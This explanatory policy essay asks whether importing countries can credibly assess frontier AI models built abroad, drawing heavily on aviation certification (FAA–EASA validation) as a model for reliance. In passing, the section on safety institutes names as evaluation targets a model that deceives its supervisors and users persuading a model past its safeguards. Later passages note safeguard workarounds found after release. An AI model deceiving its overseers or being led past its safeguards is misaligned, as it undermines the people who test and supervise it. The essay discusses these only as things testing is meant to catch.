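# Can countries without frontier AI labs credibly assess models built elsewhere?

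## What it means to assess a model built abroad

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each can write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, but people use them almost everywhere. Most governments therefore have to consider the safety of products whose makers are outside their jurisdiction. They can test the models themselves, trust the authorities in the maker's country, or do something in between. Regulators of aircraft and medical products have worked out arrangements for the same choice, but there is no settled arrangement for AI yet.

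### Who builds frontier models and who imports them

The best models keep improving, so any definition of the frontier needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines a frontier model as one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Most such models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) and customers can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. On that evidence, the best open-weight models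 are within the one-year cut-off, at least on cyber tasks.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows roughly where models come from. In 2025, the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. The figures come from a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI, which also includes models for historical importance or heavy citation, so many of them were never near the frontier. Frontier development is probably even more concentrated. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) released 42 of the year's 95 notable models.

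Few countries build frontier models, largely because of the cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the capital spending of five American technology companies above $700 billion for 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. The European Commission's tender for up to seven large AI computing sites targets about €30 billion in combined public and private funding. Japan has a serious national effort, Noetra, but its planned cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. Poorer regions are further behind. Stanford HAI counts only two state-backed AI supercomputers in South Asia. For most countries, the realistic option is therefore to use a frontier model built elsewhere.

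An importing state is a country or bloc whose people use a frontier model from a company based elsewhere. A few countries, such as Britain, are harder to classify. Google DeepMind works from London, but its parent company is American, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google. Britain does benefit from having the laboratory there. Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that the British testing body hired some of its best people from DeepMind. But Google puts the models on the market, and British MPs treat the country as an importer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes most of the leading models as the work of American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

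France has its own developer, Mistral, though Brookings points to Mistral's growing dependence on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. South Korea also builds competitive models, though Brookings ranks them below the best American and Chinese ones. Both countries import nearly everything else. Whether a country counts as an importing state depends on the model, since the United States is one whenever an American firm runs a Chinese model.

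The home regulator is the public authority that oversees a developer in the country where the developer is based. The term fits American developers only loosely. California has a law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. At the federal level, the White House and several leading companies published a joint commitment in October 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as a step toward self-regulation.

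### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to approve or ban them. Britain set up the first one in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said it would evaluate models, do safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate, certify any system as "safe", or take responsibility for release decisions. These limits still apply. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute aims to help industry raise standards and does not seek to mandate requirements.

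*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. It also points out the British institute's main weakness, that it depends on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this goodwill might be running out. A regulator can compel companies to cooperate, and the European Union's AI Office has regulatory powers as well as doing the testing work of an institute. It can request information from developers and apply sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

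An institute's basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it tends to deceive the people supervising it, or whether a determined user can persuade it to bypass its safeguards. The 2023 founding paper conceded that evaluations may never establish the full limits of a model's capabilities or prove that safeguards work. A test that finds a dangerous ability shows that the ability exists, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because a better tester might have found it.

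### Three jobs that go by the name of assessment

A minister who asks officials to "assess" a new foreign model could be asking for any of three jobs.

The most obvious form of assessment is fresh testing, in which officials run their own evaluations on the model, regardless of what its developer has found, and draw their own conclusions. People who doubt that a small country could assess a foreign model usually have this in mind.

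Officials could instead check the developer's own evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this "confirmation" and distinguishes it from the use of independent methods. The checker examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow, and may repeat some of the tests. Much of the evidence is public because most frontier developers publish a report on the safety testing of each new model, but the reports are uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological misuse. Each report gave some useful details that the other two left out, so a foreign official who read only one would have missed the kinds of information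 that another developer had published. Developers also keep some evidence private. By Stanford HAI's count, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

When officials test for local concerns, they ask how the model behaves in their language, under their law and around their infrastructure. A developer in California may never have checked whether its safeguards work in Khmer, or whether the model gives correct advice on Estonian tenancy law. Only the importing state can do some of this work. The British founding paper argued that national-security evaluations belong to governments because they require very sensitive knowledge. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a particular country's power grid would require such knowledge. In medicine, WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) similarly advises national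 authorities to draw on other regulators' work where they can, and to concentrate on what nobody else can do for them, such as monitoring how products perform on the local market.

These jobs require different people and different kinds of access. A country could be incapable of running new tests for biological weapons risk and still be better placed than anyone else to test a model in the country's own language.

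### What makes a finding credible

A finding is credible if people outside the testing body have good reason to believe it and act on it. To produce one, the tester needs access to the model, competence, independence from both the developer and the developer's government, and a way for the finding to change a decision. How much of each the tester needs depends on what it wants to claim.

The access an assessor needs depends on what is being assessed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a range from black-box access, where a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, to inspection of the parameters, training data and development records. Black-box access is enough to show that a model gives wrong drug doses in Icelandic, but not that the developer followed its own safety procedures, because prompting a model cannot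 reveal what happened inside the company.

Competence matters because incompetent testers tend to make a model look safer than it is. The British founding paper warned of an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. Readers without expertise can't easily tell a weak team's clean result from a strong team's. Strong teams are also hard for governments to build. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that public bodies have to compete for engineers with very well-funded AI companies.

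Independence and access are hard to combine. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's statements about its own model draw on inside knowledge but come with a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but too little access to judge the risk. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit work and industry. These rules address the developer's influence, but an importing state must also consider the interests of the developer's government. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Granados Hernández writes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments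 any more than on the companies' own claims. A foreign ministry cannot check a secret finding, even if it is accurate.

A country can meet the last condition without the power to ban a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and according to Granados Hernández all of them were fixed before release. The institute could not order those fixes, but it had access before the launch and a developer willing to listen. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment and the company's own assessment disagree. An importing state can still refuse to buy the model for its hospitals, attach conditions to its use, or warn the public. If a finding cannot affect any of these decisions and the developer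 ignores it, the assessment may be good research but it has not protected anyone.

### Recognition, reliance and independent review

A country can use another authority's work through recognition or reliance. Recognition means accepting the other authority's decision as its own. Reliance means using the other authority's findings as evidence but still making the decision itself. Both terms come from the regulation of medical products. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a guide from an international forum of device regulators, treats recognition as one type of reliance, but under its definition of reliance the relying authority stays "independent, responsible and accountable" for what it decides. The distinction is useful because an authority that recognises a foreign approval with little or no review has handed over most of the judgement.

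Velland is an invented country with a million and a half people, a language that nobody else speaks and no AI company of any size. An American developer releases a new frontier model, and Velland's health ministry wants to use it on the national medical advice line. An American authority has tested the model and published a finding that its safeguards are adequate.

If Velland recognises that finding, the advice line can start using the model the next morning. Recognition costs almost nothing, but Velland will have missed anything the American testers missed.

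If Velland relies on the finding, its officials take it as strong evidence on matters such as biological misuse, where they could add little. Then they look for gaps and notice that all the testing was in English. They ask a group of nurses to question the model in Vellish for three weeks, and the nurses discover that it confuses two medicines with similar local names. The ministry approves the model for the advice line but bars it from discussing doses, and it is responsible for that decision if it turns out to be wrong.

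In a full independent review, Velland would treat the American finding as background at most. It would need its own specialists in cyber security and biology, access to the model before release, and months to repeat tests that others had already run. The review might catch a serious error, but Velland might also spend a large part of its technology budget to reach the same answer.

Under reliance, Velland handles the model much as Singapore already handles medical devices. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority offers a shorter review for a device that a recognised foreign regulator has approved, if the intended use is essentially the same. The manufacturer supplies proof of the approval and a summary of the technical file. The authority can ask for more, and it makes the final decision itself. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum notes that a country can often rely on a foreign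 regulator's work using only public information, without that regulator's help.

However, a regulator can rely on a foreign counterpart only for assessments the counterpart has actually done. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator that wants to recognise a foreign counterpart's decisions, then learns that the counterpart exempts low-risk devices from registration. The regulator then uses the foreign decisions only for the devices the counterpart assesses. Velland would likewise have to find out which risks the American authority tested for, and how.

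### Four positions on what importing states should do

People who have thought about Velland's problem disagree about how much of the assessment Velland should do itself. Some would have importing states rely on the developer's home regulator, much as they rely on the state that certified an aircraft's design. Others want each importing state to assess frontier models for itself. A third group would have states pool their testing and share the results. A fourth would regulate how hospitals, banks and other organisations inside the country use the model, rather than the model itself.

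## The case for relying on the developer's home regulator

The case for relying on the home regulator starts with access to evidence. An AI company in San Francisco has its engineers, training records, test results and incident logs there, or at least within reach of American law. An American authority with the right powers could demand the records, interview the engineers and fine the company for lying, while Velland's health ministry could only ask for information.

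### Why the home regulator is better placed

Legal authority over the developer matters most for questions that testers cannot answer from outside, such as whether the developer skipped a safety test before launch or stored the model's parameters on a poorly secured server. An inspector with a right to see the developer's records can check. If the inspector finds a problem, the regulator can order the developer to fix it, and because most countries use the same model, the fix protects all of them. A small country that imports the model can usually only block it.

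Some tests also need knowledge that few countries have. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs people who know how nuclear weapons work, and most states neither employ such people nor want to. The American government employs them, and its AI testers at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST, can ask for their help. CAISSI's mandate includes working with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to develop and carry out evaluations.

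Testers of this quality are scarce, and separate national reviews would waste much of their time on duplicate work. Suppose thirty importing states each assign ten people to test the same model for biological misuse. That would occupy three hundred specialists, and the thirtieth team would mostly repeat the first team's work. Aviation regulators make the same argument about their own staff. Daeschler (2024), in *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft*, a letter from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out a plan for each agency to rely on the other's work for ordinary small aircraft, so that both would have more time for "innovative and higher-risk projects".

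A second test can be useful, since a team with different methods may catch what the first team missed. But this supports adding only one or two strong teams, and most of the thirty would be weak. If twenty weak teams reported no problems, everyone could become more confident in the model without knowing any more about it.

A review in Velland would also delay the use of new models there. If a model counts as frontier only while it is no more than a year behind the best, a six-month review could take up half of its time at the frontier. Meanwhile, callers to the medical advice line would get answers from an older model, which may well make more mistakes.

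When many countries regulate the same model, their demands can also conflict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's law and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. A developer can satisfy all three by working to the shortest deadline. Conflicting demands about the model's behaviour would cause more trouble. If one country wants a model to refuse every question about drug doses and another wants it to answer nurses, the developer has to maintain two versions, and somebody has to test both.

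### Who makes this argument for AI

The argument is easier to construct than to find. American officials and developers have made parts of it, usually for reasons of their own.

The White House made the bluntest version of this case in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico the reason was "Because they're American companies", and said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The official's argument gives an importing state a reason to wait for the US tests but no reason to trust the results,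 and waiting helps only if the US shares what it finds.

Besides testing models, CAISI is supposed to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An American official might see no conflict between these jobs, because good testing at home is a fair reason for other countries not to repeat it, but foreign officials might notice that the body reassuring them is also supposed to keep their rules away from American companies.

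Among developers, OpenAI has come closest to asking outright for deference, although it was addressing an American state. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, from August 2025, asked California to "treat frontier model developers as compliant" with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISSI (then called CAISI) or had signed the EU's code of practice. The argument that California need not repeat a competent authority's review would also apply to Velland.

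In the proposal, OpenAI was willing to count a European code, so the principle was that one competent authority is enough, whether or not it is the home regulator. A testing agreement is only a promise to cooperate with testers, so a developer could sign one, do badly on the tests and still count as compliant.

Anthropic has connected third-party testing to mutual recognition agreements, under which countries with shared standards would accept each other's results. The heads of the three leading American developers have also each proposed a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises their plans:

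- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

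Amodei's plan would be the most useful to an importing state that wants to defer, because it would produce a decision with legal force. Altman's would reverse the relationship, since Velland might itself need a certificate before it could get the best models.

For now the American review is voluntary. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models while the White House was still urging Meta to join. Those who favour deference are therefore defending an arrangement that is only partly in place. Aircraft regulation is an example of a complete one.

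### The state-of-design rule in aviation

Large airliners, like frontier models, are designed by a few companies and used in nearly every country. The state with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for an aircraft's design is called the state of design. For a Boeing, that is the United States, and its regulator, the FAA, examines the design. For an Airbus, EASA does this on behalf of the EU's member states. If the design meets the rules, the regulator issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design.

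The legal foundation is the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. Article 33 requires states to recognise the certificate of airworthiness that an individual aircraft gets from the state that registers it, if the requirements behind that certificate meet or exceed the convention's minimum standards. This is why a Kenyan airliner can land in Paris without French engineers first reviewing its design. People often cite Article 33 as the rule that makes states accept each other's aircraft, which overstates what it covers.

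When a Kenyan airline buys a type of aircraft that Kenya has never registered, Article 33 does not cover the case, and Kenya has to issue the certificate of airworthiness itself. Under Annex 8 to the convention, it needs satisfactory evidence that the design meets the appropriate requirements. Kenya may look for that evidence on its own, but in practice most states take the type certificate from the state of design as the main evidence and sometimes ask a few questions of their own.

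They do so because hardly any of them could repeat the work. Of ICAO's 193 member states, only a handful certify large airliners designed by their own industries. The United States and the EU certify most of these airliners. Brazil certifies Embraer's, Canada certifies the aircraft that Airbus sells as the A220, China certifies the C919, and Russia certifies its own. The American, European, Brazilian and Canadian authorities try to settle common questions through a joint committee, the Certification Management Team. If Velland's airline buys an Airbus, Velland has no test pilots or structural engineers who could repeat the certification.

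Under Annex 8, the state of design must keep dealing with safety problems in a design it has certified for as long as the aircraft flies. It must also send the necessary information to every state that has reported having the type on its register. States that register the type must notify the state of design when they first do so, see that fault reports reach the organisation responsible for the design, and either adopt the state of design's corrective action or make their own decision. The importing state therefore relies on both the original certificate and continuing information about later problems.

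### How the United States and the EU divide the work

The aviation safety agreement between the United States and the EU shows how far two strong authorities can rely on each other. It has been in force since 1 May 2011, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. It does not apply to Norway, Iceland, Switzerland or Liechtenstein, because they belong to EASA but not to the EU.

The working rules are in FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Revision 7 took effect on 18 November 2023, and FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists an amendment from June 2025. The certificating authority, which is the regulator in the state of design, approves the design first. The validating authority, which is the importing side's regulator, then decides how far to check that approval before accepting it, a process called validation. The FAA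 is the certificating authority and EASA the validating authority when Boeing sells to Europe, and the roles reverse when Airbus sells to America.

The FAA and EASA each agree to give the other's certification the same validity as their own. The FAA also checks exported American designs against European requirements on EASA's behalf and issues a formal statement that they comply. An earlier FAA order, *Type Validation and Post-Type Validation Procedures* (2005), set out the aim that an import should be as safe as a comparable product that the importing country had designed and certified itself.

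An approval can take one of three routes into the other system.

| Route | What goes through it | What the validating authority does first |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repair data, standard equipment, and larger changes that raise no new issue and need no new certificate | Nothing; it issues no approval of its own |
| Streamlined validation | Changes that raise no new issue but need a new or revised certificate; most new piston engines and propellers | Checks that the paperwork is complete, then issues its own certificate within 15 working days for a change or 20 for a new type |
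| Technical validation | Nearly all new aircraft types, and changes that raise a new issue | Examines selected areas of the design, then issues its own certificate |

Acceptance is close to pure recognition, while technical validation is a form of reliance.

The certificating authority chooses the route. If EASA thinks the FAA has put a project on too easy a route, it must still process the project on that route and can only mark the case for a later audit. This much deference is needed to keep every disagreement about whether to review something from turning into a review.

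The procedures limit the FAA's discretion by listing what calls for a technical review. A major design change qualifies if it meets any of ten criteria, which include new technology, an unusual use of existing technology, a new method of showing compliance, and a new exemption or special condition (an extra requirement for a feature that the ordinary rules do not cover). "New" means new to the validating authority as a whole, so a European engineer who has never seen a particular sensor cannot call it new if colleagues have already approved it.

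One of the ten criteria lets the importing agency raise its own concerns. Each agency publishes a list of safety emphasis items, which are subjects it wants to review itself for a whole class of aircraft. A subject can be listed because one of the agencies has little experience with a new standard, the two interpret a rule differently enough to affect safety, risk data point to it, or the importing agency has already had to act on a known problem.

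EASA's (2025) list for large aeroplanes includes a good example of why such lists are necessary. The European and American rules on indicators for lift and drag devices, such as wing flaps, are the same, so comparing the rulebooks would not have revealed that the two regulators applied them differently. After an accident investigation, EASA learned that the FAA had been accepting the position of the cockpit lever as proof of where the devices were. EASA wants the indicator to show the actual position of the device, since a lever can be in the right place while the flap is not.

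The agencies try to keep these lists short. Once EASA is confident that the FAA understands a European method and will apply it correctly, EASA can move the item to a second part of the list, where it no longer triggers a technical review. Each agency also counts the hours it spends on validation and has said it aims to spend fewer.

### An ordinary aeroplane and a novel one

Suppose a company in Kansas designs a four-seat aeroplane with one piston engine and one propeller, and both the engine and the propeller already have their own type certificates. The aeroplane flies no higher than 18,000 feet and no faster than 180 knots. Under the general procedures, it would still need technical validation in Europe because it is a new type. It gets lighter treatment under the low-risk process that Daeschler's letter introduced, as revised by the agencies on 25 February 2026.

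To qualify, the design must have what the agencies call a conventional architecture, meaning that it resembles aircraft both have already approved and can be shown to comply by methods both already accept. Aeroplanes of this kind are also limited to 25,000 feet and 250 knots. The process also covers simple gliders, small single-rotor helicopters and many balloons. It would not cover a battery-powered version of the Kansas aeroplane.

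The FAA certifies the aeroplane against American rules and then against European ones, including the published differences between them. EASA reads the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data, and has two months to comment. It leaves the other compliance findings to the FAA. If the design turns out to need a special condition or a new method of compliance, EASA handles only that point. The FAA then confirms in writing that the aeroplane meets the European requirements and that the manufacturer has dealt with EASA's comments. EASA then issues its own type certificate.

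The agencies are reducing the checks in steps, each depending on how the last one went, and they regard this as a halfway stage. If the problems EASA has found in American manuals (and the FAA in European ones) have gone away after two years, they plan to stop reading the manuals routinely. They eventually aim to accept low-risk designs automatically, which would require changing the agreement itself. Meanwhile, they are recording each other's comments, training staff in each other's requirements and meeting every year to compare lessons.

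Suppose an American manufacturer designs a large airliner with electronic flight controls, side sticks, touch screens in place of knobs, and large lithium batteries, all of which appear on EASA's list for large aeroplanes. The manufacturer will probably ask for concurrent validation, in which EASA works alongside the FAA from early on. If EASA started only after the FAA had finished, a European objection might force the manufacturer to redesign a completed aircraft.

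The FAA sends EASA an application package with the proposed requirements, the means of showing compliance with each, a description of every novel feature, and the delivery schedule for European customers. EASA acknowledges it within ten working days and has thirty to ask for anything missing. EASA then uses the package to draft a work plan that sets the scope and depth of its involvement. Before reading any test reports, EASA's specialists attend technical familiarisation meetings to learn how the aircraft works and what assumptions lie behind the manufacturer's methods.

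EASA uses these meetings to revise and settle the work plan. Electronic flight controls would certainly be in it. EASA holds that the usual handling tests for a conventional aeroplane do not cover everything that computerised control laws might do in service, so it wants the manufacturer to set out how it will test them. It would also ask whether the touch screens take too much of the pilots' attention and how easily a pilot could press the wrong thing. The FAA determines compliance on EASA's behalf for whatever the work plan leaves out, which for most airliners is the bulk of the aircraft.

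Even within the work plan, EASA's engineers need a written justification and a manager's approval before they review a test report or similar document. The usual grounds are that the issue is new to EASA and calls for judgement, or that it resembles something involved in an earlier accident. If EASA adds a subject that the criteria do not cover, the FAA is supposed to challenge it. European test pilots fly the aircraft to get to know it and catch late problems, but the procedures forbid them from using the flights to repeat the FAA's tests.

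When EASA has finished its part, it tells the FAA. The FAA completes its certification and states that the airliner complies with the European requirements, and EASA issues a European type certificate. EASA's specialists may have spent years on a few of the airliner's systems. They read only some manuals for the Kansas aeroplane, which also receives a European type certificate.

### Audits and disagreements

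Because so many approvals pass without technical review, each agency checks a sample of the other's work afterwards. Every year the validating authority requests the files for some of the approvals it accepted without review and checks them at its own offices. It also audits projects that went through streamlined validation, mainly to see whether the other agency classified them correctly. The agencies use the results in training and to revise the rules. An audit can reopen an old certificate only if it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental requirements. Manufacturers can therefore depend on their certificates, but some weak approvals that are not obviously dangerous will stand.

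When the agencies disagree about what a rule means, the agency that wrote it decides, so the FAA cannot tell EASA how to interpret a European requirement. For other disputes, the two project managers refer the matter up through their management until it reaches a joint board of senior officials. If the question is likely to come up again for Brazil and Canada, the board can refer it to the Certification Management Team.

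The process is different when EASA believes that an American aircraft in service is unsafe and the FAA does not. EASA must consult the FAA, consider its written reasons, and hold a call between managers before acting alone. It can then issue its own mandatory order. The procedures leave the final decision about an aircraft to the authority of the state that registers it. EASA gives up a great deal of checking under this agreement but keeps the power to ground an aircraft.

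### When reliance is reasonable

The two agencies can defer to each other this much because other things are already in place. To defer to an AI regulator in the same way, an importing state would need most of them.

The FAA and its European counterpart have rulebooks close enough to compare. Each agency reviews the other's standards and publishes the differences that would require a design change or extra tests, so the FAA knows what to check on Europe's behalf. AI has no equivalent process, and CSIS found that existing frameworks disagree even about who should carry the obligations and which models the rules should cover. If Velland wanted CAISSI to check a model against Vellish requirements, Velland would first have to write requirements that a tester could apply.

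The certificate also has legal force. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for normal passenger service without one, and the authority can suspend or revoke it, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to hand over the evidence. If the FAA revokes the type certificate of an American aircraft, it informs EASA, which then revokes its own acceptance. By contrast, CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Even if its testers are excellent, a developer can stop answering their questions, and a bad result does not take the model off the market. An agency of the kind Amodei proposes would do more to fill this gap than better tests would.

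Competence is harder to establish than legal force, because an authority has to show it over years. The agreement with the EU rests on a formal finding that the two certification systems are compatible in structure and performance. Even that finding doesn't guarantee competence, since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the FAA had certified the model and EASA had validated it. The agencies therefore have to tell each other about significant changes in their legal responsibilities, management structure, key staff and the tasks they delegate to industry, and either can ask for a meeting to reconsider the arrangement.

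A recent change at CAISSI shows why a foreign partner would want such a rule. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request might be harmless. But under the aviation rules, a significant change of this kind would call for notice to the foreign partner, whereas other governments could learn of this one from the news.

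Sampling the home regulator's work is probably the easiest of these conditions to copy. An importing state could ask for the complete test files on two or three models a year and have its own specialists, or a neighbour's, review them. This would take far fewer people than fresh testing, but it would need the home regulator's consent, which Velland is in a weaker position to get than the EU. Europe and America export aircraft to each other, so each suffers if it becomes careless or secretive. Velland exports no models, so CAISSI would lose little by refusing.

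Finally, someone has to tell other countries about problems found after approval. Under the procedures, the state of design tracks faults and accidents, investigates anything that looks unsafe, and tells the other side what is wrong and how to fix it. In an emergency, it notifies the other side before publishing. This duty may matter even more for AI than for aircraft, because users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards long after its release. California's law requires large developers to report serious incidents to a state office, but it does not require anyone to warn the other countries where people use the model.

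## The case for independent assessment by each importing state

EASA can leave most of the assessment of an American airliner to the FAA partly because its own engineers know what to ask about the rest. Few importing states have experts who can do the same for AI. Supporters of national assessment want each importing state to have a team that can test frontier models and reach its own view, even if the home regulator has already reached one.

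### How governments make the case

The British prime minister who announced the first AI safety institute made an early version of this argument. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. His complaint was about companies, so a competent American regulator would address most of it.

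More recent statements are about dependence on other countries. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the most advanced AI for cyber security. It also notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and says the EU urgently needs some of that expertise within its borders. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027.

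In April, Britain's technology secretary similarly argued in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that Britain needs more control and leverage over AI, and cited the AI Security Institute as one of the country's strengths (Kendall, 2026). After Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could discover new cyber vulnerabilities, the institute "tested and verified those claims".

These officials were speaking for Britain and for a bloc of 27 countries, and none of them said that every importer should do the same. Kendall wanted to pool research with other middle powers, and told reporters that many countries hoped to learn from the British institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). To extend the case to a country like Velland, its supporters need at least one of these arguments to work:

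1. The home government has commercial and security interests in its developers' success. Importing states do not share those interests. Therefore, an importing state needs its own assessment.
2. Every reviewer misses some faults, and a reviewer with different methods will miss different ones. Therefore, a second review will catch some of what the first let through.
3. Some harms depend on a country's language, law or infrastructure, and no foreign regulator will test for them. Therefore, the country has to do it.
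4. Reliance is justified only if the other authority does good work. A state that cannot test models cannot judge that work. Therefore, it cannot tell whether its reliance is justified.

### Whether the home government's interests differ

The interests of the United States and importing states clearly differ in some respects. The American testing centre is also supposed to resist foreign regulation of American companies, and the White House has asked developers to hold models back from British testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain went 17 days without access. In a House of Lords debate on the American export controls of June 2026 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), one peer said Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. Another replied that the Americans had acted on real security flaws and had no hidden agenda.

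But the export controls cut off access to models, which testing does not prevent. The British institute had tested both models before their release, and Britain lost access to them anyway. Much of the writing on "AI sovereignty" is also about access, so it is weak support for national testing. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* says that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Researchers at the University of Surrey worry that if Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models and asked its allies to follow, a country's main supply of AI and its fallback would both depend on the American government. These are good reasons to want a second supplier, but a second test report would not solve either problem.

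The argument supports national assessment only if the home government hides or softens what its testers find. That government has a motive to do so, but the peers gave no example of it. A more ordinary problem is that two honest governments can see the same finding and accept different amounts of risk. The United States gets jobs, tax revenue and military advantages from its AI companies, so it might reasonably tolerate a risk that Velland would not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that decisions about acceptable risk must be made by a government accountable to its own parliament. That seems right, but Velland already keeps that decision under reliance.

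Importing states have commercial interests too, and a country with AI testing to sell has a reason to say that more testing is necessary. The same committee hopes that Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance (the business of testing and verifying AI systems), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

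### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and an American reviewer and a Vellish reviewer each miss 20 of them. If the Vellish reviewer is no more likely to miss the faults the American missed than any others, the Vellish reviewer finds 16 of those 20, and both miss only 4. If they miss the same faults, the Vellish reviewer finds only the 80 the American already found, and both miss the other 20.

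The share that both reviewers miss is the first reviewer's miss rate times the fraction of those misses that the second reviewer also misses. If each reviewer misses 20% and their errors are independent, the share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the Vellish reviewer misses 60% of what the Americans missed, because the two teams think alike, the share is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A much weaker Vellish team could do equally well. If it missed 60% of all faults, but independently of the Americans, the two teams together would still miss 12%. So a weak team with its own methods can add as much as a strong team that shares many of the first team's blind spots. This is the best answer to the worry that most national reviews would waste specialists, although it does not hold if the weak teams all copy the same methods.

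The second reviewer can also find more faults by focusing on what the first did not examine than by working independently. If Velland looks mainly where the Americans did not, it might find nearly all of the 20 remaining faults. EASA similarly lists the subjects it wants to examine itself and leaves the rest to the FAA. Repeating the entire American review would take more staff and might find fewer faults.

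### When two reviews share their errors

Errors that both reviewers make are hard for outsiders to notice. If both miss the same 20 of 100 faults, they submit identical lists of the other 80, and Velland's health minister will probably take the agreement as proof that the lists are complete.

If two assessment teams both rely on the developer's test logs, a mistake in the logs misleads both. If both use the same test suites, they miss whatever the suites leave out. Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game* describes a report by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which warned that many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) cover only single, narrow tasks and that people can manipulate them to get favourable results. A second team that runs the same flawed benchmark will mostly confirm that the first team ran it correctly.

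Shared software is less of a problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and some American evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's free framework for running evaluations. A bug in Inspect could affect all of them, but two teams can use the same framework to ask very different questions.

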